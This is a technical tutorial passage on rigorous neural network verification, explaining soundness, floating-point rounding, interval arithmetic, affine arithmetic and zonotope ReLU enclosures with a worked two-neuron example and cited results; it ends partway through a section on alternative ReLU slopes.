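# Rigorous neural network verification by branch and bound with interval and affine arithmetic, compared with MILP

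## What does a verifier prove, and why does it need bounds?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. Testing, by contrast, runs the network on a sample of inputs and counts the errors. Much verification research concerns image classifiers, whose label for a picture can change after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Zombori (2025), in *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods*, mentions a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where a verifier can check that the network never commands a turn in a trivially unsafe direction.

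### ReLU networks

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn + b

It then applies an activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The last layer usually has no activation function, so its outputs can be positive or negative.

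Everything in this calculation is linear except the ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each. An input's region depends on which neurons receive a positive z and which a negative one.

Some neurons are stable, meaning that their z keeps the same sign over all the inputs of interest. If z is always negative, the neuron outputs 0, and if z is always positive, it outputs z. In both cases a verifier can drop the ReLU and treat the neuron as linear. The difficulty of verification comes from the unstable neurons, whose z can take either sign.

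The following network is small enough to solve by hand and will serve as the standing example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1], and

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 - x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

Both z1 and z2 run from -2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. That gives four combinations of signs, and y has a different linear formula in each.

| z1 | z2 | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
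| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 - x2 | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the true range of y is [0, 2]. The network reaches the maximum along the whole edge x1 = 1, where y = (1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = 2.

If the input intervals were smaller, with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from -0.25 to 0.25, z1 and z2 would both be at least 0.25. Both neurons would then be stable, and y would equal 2·x1 throughout these intervals.

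### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input region X and an output property Y. The question is whether f(x) satisfies Y for every x in X. An input in X whose output violates Y is a counterexample, and a single one makes the property false.

The input region is usually a box, meaning that each input can take any value in its own interval, regardless of the others. In a typical example, Zombori's experiments with handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, hence 784 inputs, with brightness scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The region around an image contains every image on this scale whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1. The property to prove is that the network gives all of these images the same label as the original, so the output for the original digit must stay above the other nine. Researchers call a network with this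 property robust at that image. The region is too large to check by testing each image, since the box has 2^784 corners alone.

In the running example, the region is the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1], and the property to prove is that y stays below 2.75. This property holds with a margin of 0.75.

Both kinds of property can be reduced to whether one number is positive. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) do this by adding layers to the end of the network until it has a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds. For the digit classifier, that output is the original digit's score minus the highest of the other nine scores. For the example, it is 2.75 - y. The property is true if the minimum of this output over the region is positive, and that minimum is the margin by which it is true.

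The ReLUs make computing that minimum exactly NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Without them, the problem would be a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. The two in the table above gave four cases, and fifty could give more than 10^15.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier may report that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is inconclusive. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, at least when the violation is not very small. There is no such quick check for the answer "holds", which is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so anyone who relies on that answer has to trust the verifier.

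A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every problem. Soundness matters more for safety, and completeness is worth little without it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count a verifier as complete if it confirms every true property, and they note that a mere search for counterexamples can meet this standard. The search only has to answer "true" whenever it finds none. It will then confirm every true property, since a true property has no counterexamples, but it will also confirm any false property whose counterexamples it misses.

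Authors use "sound" and "complete" differently. Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" only for methods that can only refute properties, and "incomplete" only for methods that can prove only some true properties. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines soundness as above, but its definition of completeness also requires that every reported violation be real. It lists termination after finitely many steps as a separate requirement.

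The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, penalises unsoundness heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

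### What a bound can settle

To prove that y stays below 2.75, a verifier only needs a valid upper bound, which is a number U such that y ≤ U is guaranteed at every input in the region. If U is 2.5, the proof is finished, because 2.5 is less than 2.75. The verifier does not have to find the exact maximum of y or the input that attains it.

This makes verification easier than general optimisation. Kearfott (2010), in *Interval Computations, Rigor and Non-Rigor in Deterministic Continuous Global Optimization*, gives the example of a mathematician who has reduced a proof to showing that a function is at least 1 everywhere. The mathematician needs a guaranteed lower bound, not every point where the function is smallest. Kearfott says that, for methods that offer guarantees, finding such a bound is significantly easier in practice than finding every minimiser, partly because the search can stop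 once the bounds on the minimum are tight.

Now suppose the verifier uses a cruder method and bounds each term separately. ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) are each at most 2, so y is at most U = 4. This bound is valid and would prove that y stays below 5. It is loose because it adds two maxima that never occur together. Reaching z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1, while z2 = 2 requires x2 = -1. U = 4 alone therefore does not show whether y exceeds 2.75 for some input or whether only the bound does.

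Liu and colleagues make the same point in terms of sets. Many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all reachable outputs and possibly some unreachable ones. If the whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of the set violates the property, the network may never produce any of the outputs in that part, so a verifier that reported a violation on this evidence could be wrong. It has to answer "unknown", look for an actual counterexample, or compute a tighter set.

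A verifier can also use lower bounds to find counterexamples. If it could show that y is at least 2.75 over an entire region, every input there would be a counterexample. But one counterexample is enough, and a verifier can often find one by evaluating the network at likely points. In the example, x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 2. That is not a counterexample, but together with U = 4 it shows that the true maximum is between 2 and 4.

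An invalid bound is much worse than a loose one, which only makes the verifier run longer. If a faulty calculation returned U = 1.9 for the example, the verifier would "prove" the false claim that y stays below 1.95. Nobody would make an error that large on two neurons, but computer arithmetic constantly makes very small errors of the same kind.

### Floating-point arithmetic and rigour

Computers represent real numbers in floating-point form, as a signed significand times a power of two. The common 64-bit format uses one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand. It can represent only finitely many numbers, and the gaps between neighbours grow with the size of the numbers. The first representable number after 1 is 1 + 2^-52, a gap of about 2.2 × 10^-16. Zombori calculates that the gap near 10^20 is 16,384.

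When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the computer normally rounds it to the nearer one. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap just above 2^54 is 4, so 2^54 + 1 rounds to 2^54 and (2^54 + 1) - 2^54 gives 0. Reordering the sum as (2^54 - 2^54) + 1 gives 1, although the two expressions are equal in ordinary algebra. The result can also depend on the number format. Szász and colleagues point out that 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

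A neuron in a realistic network adds up hundreds of products, and the usual definition of a network does not fix the order of the additions. The differences between the results of different orders are usually tiny and harmless, but they become a problem when a result lies very close to a threshold, or when large numbers cancel as in the example above.

The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into the first difficulty when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, they relaxed a property's constraints by a small tolerance when checking whether an input violated it. The relaxed problem can have a counterexample when the original has none, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that under the 2026 rules, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it meets the original specification without any tolerance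 when a fixed version of a standard program runs the network. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 10^-4 still earns its points but doesn't overturn a proof. They call this a compromise because the reference program itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

A verifier that is sound on paper can be unsound on a computer because of rounding errors. A verifier is rigorous if it remains sound when its own rounding errors are taken into account. Kearfott makes the same distinction for optimisation software generally. He separates procedures that search systematically for the global optimum but assume exact computer arithmetic from procedures whose bounds hold as mathematical statements. Both use much the same techniques, though he adds that the rigorous programs have mostly been slower and have solved fewer problems. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on that the distinction matters for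 neural networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they constructed cases that exposed two verifiers as unsound.

### Two approaches

One family of verifiers translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. For each unstable neuron, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records which side of zero z lies on. In exact arithmetic, the constraints allow exactly the values that the network can produce, so a solver that runs to completion settles the question. However, almost all MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, and their rounding errors can produce false proofs. The exact encoding also needs a lower and an upper bound on z for every unstable neuron before the solver can start.

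The other family computes ranges for the network's values instead of representing the network exactly. Interval arithmetic computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and affine arithmetic refines this by recording how the values depend on shared inputs. The resulting ranges are usually too wide, as the bound of 4 was, so the verifier splits the input region into smaller boxes and tries again. This procedure is called branch and bound. The advantage of this approach is that each step is an elementary operation, and the program can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up to keep the exact value within the range.

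Many tools combine the two. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound calculations with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it also passes those bounds to a MILP formulation. The choice is harder when the aim is rigour. Zombori judges that MILP solvers evaluate network models very efficiently but their results cannot be fully trusted, while interval arithmetic can be sound but works only on problems of very limited complexity.

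## How does interval arithmetic bound a neuron's output?

Interval arithmetic operates on ranges instead of single numbers. An interval [l, u] stands for an unknown number between l and u, and every operation returns an interval that contains all possible results. Ramon Moore set out the method in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) cites Moore's book for the method and Warwick Tucker's work on Smale's 14th problem as an example of its importance elsewhere in mathematics.

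### The operations

A ReLU network needs only three interval operations:

- Addition: [l, u] + [l', u'] = [l + l', u + u']
- Multiplication by a weight w: [w·l, w·u] if w is positive or zero, and [w·u, w·l] if w is negative
- ReLU: [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]

Multiplying by a negative weight reverses the order of numbers, so it swaps the two ends of the interval. The third rule works because ReLU(z) never decreases as z increases, so the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest. The same rule applies to other activation functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

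For the neuron z = 2·x1 - 3·x2 + 1, with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [-1, 2], the term 2·x1 lies in [0, 2] and -3·x2 lies in [-6, 3]. Adding these intervals and the bias of 1 gives z in [-5, 6], so the output after the ReLU lies in [0, 6].

### The layer rule

For a whole layer, it is quicker to describe each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u - l)/2. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use the following rule for a layer with weight matrix W and biases b:

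new centre = W·c + b

new radius = |W|·r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. In the example above, the centres are 0.5 and 0.5, and the radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The new centre is 2·0.5 - 3·0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the new radius is 2·0.5 + 3·1.5 = 5.5, so the output interval is again [-5, 6].

The proof that this interval contains every reachable value is short. Any input in the box can be written as xi = ci + ti·ri, with each ti between -1 and 1. Substituting this into the formula for a neuron gives

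z = (w1·c1 + ... + wn·cn + b) + (w1·r1·t1 + ... + wn·rn·tn)

The first bracket is the new centre. In the second, each term lies between -|wi|·ri and |wi|·ri, so z differs from the new centre by at most |w1|·r1 + ... + |wn|·rn, which is the new radius. The ReLU preserves order, so applying it to both ends of an interval bounds the result for every value between them. If the intervals that enter a layer contain the true values, so do the intervals that leave it. The input box contains every allowed input by definition, so the intervals at every later layer, including the output, contain the true values too. This assumes exact arithmetic, but a program can keep the intervals valid despite rounding errors by rounding outward.

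The bound for a single neuron over a box is also exact, because z reaches the upper end when each ti is 1 where wi is positive and -1 where wi is negative. The first layer's intervals therefore have no slack, and any looseness enters in later layers.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) also note in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that a smaller input box never gives a wider result, and that a box containing only a single point gives the network's exact output. Both properties matter for branch and bound, which relies on the bounds improving as the boxes shrink.

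Bounding the neurons' outputs with interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. An ordinary evaluation multiplies each layer's weight matrix W by one vector, while the interval calculation needs two multiplications per layer, W by the centres and |W| by the radii. Working with the two ends of the intervals directly would take four. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured an average time for the interval calculation of 0.058 seconds on an ordinary processor and under a thousandth of a second on a graphics processor.

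### Why the example gives [0, 4]

In the running example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The weights are 1 and 1 for z1, and 1 and -1 for z2. Both z1 and z2 therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, which gives the interval [-2, 2], their true range. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The output y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so its interval has centre 2 and radius 2. This bounds y by [0, 4], while its true range is [0, 2].

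The bound is too high because the two ReLUs never both equal 2 for the same input. Their intervals allow every pair (ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2)) in a square, but the network can produce only the pairs in half of it, the triangle where the two values add up to at most 2.

This is an example of the dependency problem, in which bounds widen because a calculation treats related quantities as independent. Baader and colleagues illustrate it with x - x for x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1]. It treats the two x's as separate numbers, so the result has to include the difference between any two numbers from 0 to 1.

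Interval arithmetic overestimates the output range even when the ReLUs add no error. On the smaller box, with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from -0.25 to 0.25, both neurons are stable and y = 2·x1 lies in [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds z1 and z2 by [0.25, 1.25] and y by [0.5, 2.5], which is twice the true width. The x2 terms cancel in z1 + z2, but each neuron's interval radius includes 0.25 for x2, and interval addition sums the radii. The bound is still tight enough to prove that y stays below 2.75 on this box.

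On other problems the excess prevents a proof. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small classifier with two inputs in [-1, 1]. The wrong label's score minus the right label's score is at most -0.3, so the classifier is robust over the whole square. The interval upper bound on this difference is 0.6, which doesn't prove robustness because it is above zero.

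A verifier can avoid some of the lost precision at the last layer. Suppose two scores are 3·h and 2·h, where h is a neuron's output in [0, 1]. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting puts their difference in [-2, 3]. Subtracting the weights first gives 1·h, which lies in [0, 1]. Gowal and colleagues do this for every pair of labels by merging the last linear layer with the property, and they report a small but consistent improvement. This merging doesn't help with dependencies that arise in earlier layers.

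### How the excess grows with depth

Mao and colleagues derive exact formulas for the excess in deep linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation functions. For L layers with weight matrices W1 to WL:

true radius = |WL···W2·W1|·r

interval radius = |WL|···|W2|·|W1|·r

The formulas differ only in where the absolute values are applied. For the true radius, they are applied after multiplying the matrices, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel first. The interval calculation applies them at every layer, which prevents this cancellation.

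The ratio of the interval radius to the true radius can grow exponentially with depth. If z1 and z2 from the example's first layer pass, without ReLUs, into a second layer with the same weights, the outputs are z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 - z2 = 2·x2. Both have a true radius of 2, but interval arithmetic gives a radius of 2 + 2 = 4. Every further pair of such layers doubles the true radius and quadruples the interval radius.

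| Layers | True radius | Interval radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Putting a ReLU after each layer would not change these figures if the biases were large enough to keep every neuron's input positive.

Mao and colleagues prove that deep linear networks with random initial weights behave similarly. They measure tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius, and it falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. Interval bounds can be just as loose for trained networks. With input intervals 0.02 wide, Szász and Bánhelyi got output intervals with an average width of 1,088.51 for their network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. A method that carries linear expressions through the network instead of plain intervals enclosed the same outputs in an average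 width of 1.20, so the plain intervals were at least about 900 times too wide. For their smallest network, with three layers of 50 neurons, the two widths were 4.70 and 0.62.

### Training a network to have tight intervals

A verifier cannot change a network's weights, but training can steer them towards values that keep the intervals tight. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that this works well. At each training step, their program computes interval bounds for a region around each training image. It then constructs a worst case by setting the correct label's score to the lower end of its interval and every other label's score to the upper end. The training loss is a weighted sum of the error on the image itself and the error on this worst case. Reducing the second term pushes the network to classify the whole region correctly and to keep its intervals narrow.

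During training, the region grows slowly from radius zero to its full size, and the worst case gradually gains weight until it counts for half of the loss. Gowal and colleagues tested the method with parts left out and found that the region must grow gradually. One pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds for their smallest digit classifier, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training and 2 minutes for a rival method with more elaborate bounds.

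They then checked how loose the interval bounds still were on the trained networks. The verified error is the share of test images for which a verifier fails to prove that the whole region gets the correct label. The table compares the verified error from intervals alone with that from a MILP solver, for handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN).

| Images | Radius of the region | Intervals alone | MILP solver |
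|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

If the solver didn't finish an image within ten minutes, it fell back on an LP relaxation, so its figures may be slightly too high. Even so, interval arithmetic proved nearly as much in most rows with a tiny fraction of the computation.

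This holds only for networks trained in this way. Adversarial training, another common method, trains the network on altered images found by an attack, without computing any bounds. Szász and Bánhelyi measured an average interval output width of 96.23 for one adversarially trained network with six layers of 500 neurons, compared with 35.15 for a normally trained network of the same size. A third network, trained against stronger attacks, averaged 29.60. Mao and colleagues likewise found that training methods without interval bounds barely increase tightness.

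They also showed that in a two-layer linear network, the interval bounds are exact for every box if and only if, for each input and output, all paths between them contribute with the same sign. The running example violates this condition even without its ReLUs. The input x1 reaches y with a positive sign through both neurons, but x2 reaches it with a positive sign through one and a negative sign through the other. The condition is severe because, when the two layers together map d inputs to d outputs and no weight is zero, only 2d - 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. For 100 inputs and outputs, that is 199 of 10,000 signs.

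Such restrictions reduce accuracy. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues' network mislabelled 84.04% of unaltered test images, compared with 48.84% for a normally trained network. Mao and colleagues report that methods that train with tighter bounds have consistently done worse than those using interval bounds, which earlier researchers attributed to harder optimisation problems. They also report that the best methods as of 2023 all still used interval bounds, usually combined with adversarial training.

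### What interval analysis can certify

The accuracy lost in training raises the question of whether accurate networks with tight intervals exist at all. Baader and colleagues proved that they do. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box within that set,

[l + δ, u - δ] ⊆ N ⊆ [l - δ, u + δ]

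where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f over the box, and N is the interval computed for the network. N therefore extends beyond the true range by at most δ at either end. If the box is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

The theorem concerns the choice of network, since two networks can compute the same function but have different interval bounds. In the running example, y never exceeds 2 over the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1], so the network y' = 2 - ReLU(2 - y) has the same outputs as y. Interval arithmetic bounds y by [0, 4], so it bounds 2 - y by [-2, 2], ReLU(2 - y) by [0, 2], and y' by [0, 2], which is exact.

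One such cap does not make the bound exact for every smaller box, so the proof uses many. Baader and colleagues cut f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a small network for each, capped so that its interval stays within the slice. Only the few slices near the minimum and maximum of f over a box can then add to the error. This construction does not help verify a given network, because adding the cap at 2 requires already knowing that y never exceeds 2.

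### What it cannot certify

Mirman and colleagues proved a theorem that at first seems to contradict this. It concerns a network f that must be negative at -2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so regions of radius below 1 around them do not overlap. The theorem is that no feedforward ReLU network of any size lets interval analysis prove the correct sign on all three regions for every radius below 1.

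The proof assumes that such a network exists. It would be positive everywhere between -1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(-1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points on a line, there is an interval strictly between them for which interval arithmetic gives a result containing that value. So there is an interval [a, b] strictly inside [-1, 1] whose result contains 0. Any region around the middle point that covers [a, b] also has a result containing 0, so the analysis cannot prove that f is positive there.

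For example, the function f(x) = 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x), which equals 1 - |x|, has the correct sign on all three regions for every radius ε below 1. On the middle region [-ε, ε], both ReLU terms lie in [0, ε], so interval arithmetic bounds f(x) within [1 - 2ε, 1]. This bound proves that f is positive there only when ε is below 0.5.

The two theorems are compatible because a suitable network exists for each radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them. For a radius of 0.99, for example, 1 - |x| is at least 0.01 on the middle region and at most -0.01 on the outer regions, so the theorem of Baader and colleagues with δ = 0.005 supplies a network that intervals can certify. This margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain the gap on CIFAR-10 between about 60% certified accuracy and over 95% standard accuracy. The three-point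 theorem only weakly supports this explanation, since such benchmarks fix a radius in advance.

Their second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It places points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, labels them alternately -1 and 1, and requires the network to output exactly these labels at the points. For any radius α with 0 < α ≤ 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval analysis cannot prove the correct sign within α of every point for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough. The limitation comes from the interval analysis, since there is always a network with one hidden layer that classifies all these regions correctly. To make its output rise and fall repeatedly, the network has to cancel steep slopes against each other, but interval arithmetic adds up their sizes instead.

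Deeper networks avoid this second limit, but finding them may be impractical. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the existence theorem from ReLU to most activation functions in use. Its construction, like that of Baader and colleagues, grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. The paper also proves that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A network with tight intervals would give the approximate range of the function it computes, and for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, finding that range to within any δ below 1/2 is harder than any NP-complete problem.

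More precise methods ease some of these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) consider networks whose computed bounds are exact, without the tolerance δ. Interval analysis cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes certain convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, but tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for more of these functions. With several inputs, however, even the tightest relaxations that treat each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for networks that compute convex, monotone piecewise linear functions.

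## How does affine arithmetic keep track of dependence?

An interval gives a quantity's range but not what the quantity depends on, so interval arithmetic cannot cancel related terms. Affine arithmetic replaces each interval with a linear expression in unknowns that several quantities can share. João Comba and Jorge Stolfi published the method in 1993 for computer graphics, and Stolfi developed it further with Luiz Henrique de Figueiredo.

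### Affine forms

An affine form represents a quantity x as

x = c + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + ... + an·en

In the affine form x = c + a1e1 + ... + anen, c is the centre and e1 to en are noise symbols, which are unknowns between -1 and 1. Each noise symbol stands for one source of uncertainty, such as the value of an input, and its coefficient measures how strongly that source affects x. Every operation must preserve the condition that there is a single choice of values for the noise symbols that makes every form equal to the true value of its quantity (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003, *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*).

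An interval [l, u] becomes the affine form (l + u)/2 + (u - l)/2·e, where e is a new noise symbol. An affine form c + a1·e1 + ... + an·en becomes the interval [c - r, c + r], where r = |a1| + ... + |an|. Converting a form to an interval discards all information about dependence, so a verifier usually delays this conversion until a step requires a range.

A weighted sum of affine forms is another affine form. For two forms with centres c and c' and coefficients ai and ai',

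w·x + w'·x' + b = (w·c + w'·c' + b) + (w·a1 + w'·a1')·e1 + ... + (w·an + w'·an')·en

This is ordinary algebra, so the result is exact in real arithmetic, although a program must add a term to cover rounding errors. In x - x, every coefficient cancels and the result is 0, whereas interval arithmetic gave [-1, 1] for x in [0, 1]. Similarly, 3x - x equals 2x.

In the running example, the smaller box had x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from -0.25 to 0.25. The forms are x1 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 and x2 = 0.25·e2, and both neurons are stable, so

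- ReLU(z1) = z1 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2
- ReLU(z2) = z2 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 - 0.25·e2
- y = 1.5 + 0.5·e1

The range of y is therefore [1, 2], which is exact, while interval arithmetic gave [0.5, 2.5]. The same cancellation works at any depth. Affine forms give the true radius for the 20-layer linear network, where interval arithmetic gave a radius 1,024 times too large.

When a property compares two scores, subtracting their affine forms also cancels dependence from earlier layers. With intervals, merging the last layer with the property could not do this. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give an example with the scores y0 = 3·e0 + 2·e1 - 2 and y1 = e0 + 2·e1, where the property is y0 ≤ y1. The separate ranges, [-7, 3] and [-3, 3], overlap, so they don't settle whether the property holds. But y0 - y1 = 2·e0 - 2 lies in [-4, 0], which proves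 it. Their verifier, PyRAT, checks such properties this way.

### Zonotopes

Affine forms that share noise symbols have a joint range, the set of values they can take together. In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 - e2. Both lie in [-2, 2], but the pair (z1, z2) lies in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). The diamond has half the area of the square that the two intervals allow, and it excludes (2, 2).

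The joint range of a set of affine forms is a zonotope. The coordinates of its centre are the forms' centres, and each noise symbol lets a point move along one direction, here (1, 1) for e1 and (1, -1) for e2. In two dimensions, n symbols produce a polygon with at most 2n sides. The zonotope is a box when no two quantities share a noise symbol.

For a whole layer, a program stores a vector c of centres and a matrix G of coefficients, with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The columns are the zonotope's generators. A layer with weights W and biases b then changes them as follows:

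new centres = W·c + b

new coefficients = W·G

Unlike the interval rule, this keeps the signs of the weights, and the program takes absolute values only when it reads off a range.

Timon Gehr and colleagues were the first to use zonotopes to verify neural networks, in their 2018 verifier AI2. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) also credits AI2 with first applying abstract interpretation, a general method of program analysis based on over-approximation, to neural networks. AI2 handled the ReLU with a slow and imprecise general-purpose operation that encloses two zonotopes in one. DeepZ, the verifier Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced this operation with a formula designed for the ReLU.

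### Enclosing a ReLU

Only unstable neurons, where z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, need an approximation. An affine form cannot represent the bend in the ReLU exactly, so DeepZ encloses the function between two parallel lines.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is

s = u/(u - l)

and its equation is s·(z - l). The ReLU never rises above this line because its graph bends upwards. The lower line is s·z, which has the same slope and passes through the origin. Since s is between 0 and 1, s·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Together,

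s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·z - s·l

The vertical gap between the lines is -s·l. Half of it is

m = -ul/(2(u - l))

which is positive because l is negative. The line s·z + m runs midway between the two, and ReLU(z) never differs from it by more than m. Therefore

ReLU(z) = s·z + m + m·e_new

for some value of the new noise symbol e_new between -1 and 1. The program multiplies the centre and coefficients of z by s, adds m to the centre, and appends the new symbol with coefficient m.

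The true value of e_new depends on z, but later calculations treat the symbol as independent. Stolfi and de Figueiredo use the size of a new symbol's coefficient as a measure of the information lost. For an interval of a given width, m is largest when zero is in the middle, reaching an eighth of the width. It is close to zero when the neuron is nearly stable.

For z in [l, u], the new form has the range [-2m, u]. The lower end is below zero, although a ReLU's output is never negative. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match both the flat and the sloped part of a ReLU's graph.

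### The running example

Both z1 and z2 run from -2 to 2 on the full square, so s = 2/4 = 0.5 and m = 4/8 = 0.5. The two neurons produce

- ReLU(z1) = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
- ReLU(z2) = 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

Adding them cancels x2 and leaves

y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The absolute values of the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, so y lies in 1 ± 2, or [-1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gave [0, 4], so the affine upper bound is tighter but the lower bound is looser.

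The upper bound of 3 still doesn't prove that y stays below 2.75. But the affine form also gives a bound that depends on x1, y ≤ x1 + 2, which proves the property wherever x1 is below 0.75. Only the strip with x1 from 0.75 to 1 remains undecided.

Affine arithmetic can also give a wider range overall than interval arithmetic. If y were ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the two terms would share no variables, so interval arithmetic would give the exact range [0, 2]. The affine form would be 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 + 0.25·e3 + 0.25·e4, with range [-1, 2].

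A verifier can do both calculations and intersect the resulting intervals, because the true value lies in both. In the running example, this gives [0, 3]. PyRAT runs interval arithmetic alongside its other methods by default for this reason. In a deeper network, the intersection also gives tighter bounds l and u for the next ReLUs, which reduces their m and may prove some of them stable.

Intersecting the ranges doesn't change the affine form itself, which still allows negative values of y. A constrained zonotope removes these values by restricting the noise symbols. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) adds two constraints for each unstable neuron, requiring its output to be at least 0 and at least z. Lemesle and colleagues add the same constraints. Finding a quantity's range then requires solving a linear program.

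PyRAT does this without an external solver. If a quantity g is never negative, then y ≥ y - k·g for every k ≥ 0, so any lower bound on y - k·g is also a lower bound on y. PyRAT can try any such multiples of the constraints, because a poor choice loosens the bound but never invalidates it. In the running example, the constraints include ReLU(z1) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z2) ≥ 0. Subtracting the affine forms of both ReLUs from that of y leaves exactly 0, so y ≥ 0. The upper bound remains 3.

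### Other slopes

The slope s is not the only valid choice. Singh and colleagues show that any slope k from 0 to 1 works if the lines are far enough apart. The lower line is always k·z. The upper line must pass through (u, u) when k is below s and through (l, 0) when k is above s. The area between the lines over [l, u] is

(1 - k)·u·(u - l) for k ≤ s

k·(-l)·(u - l) for k ≥ s

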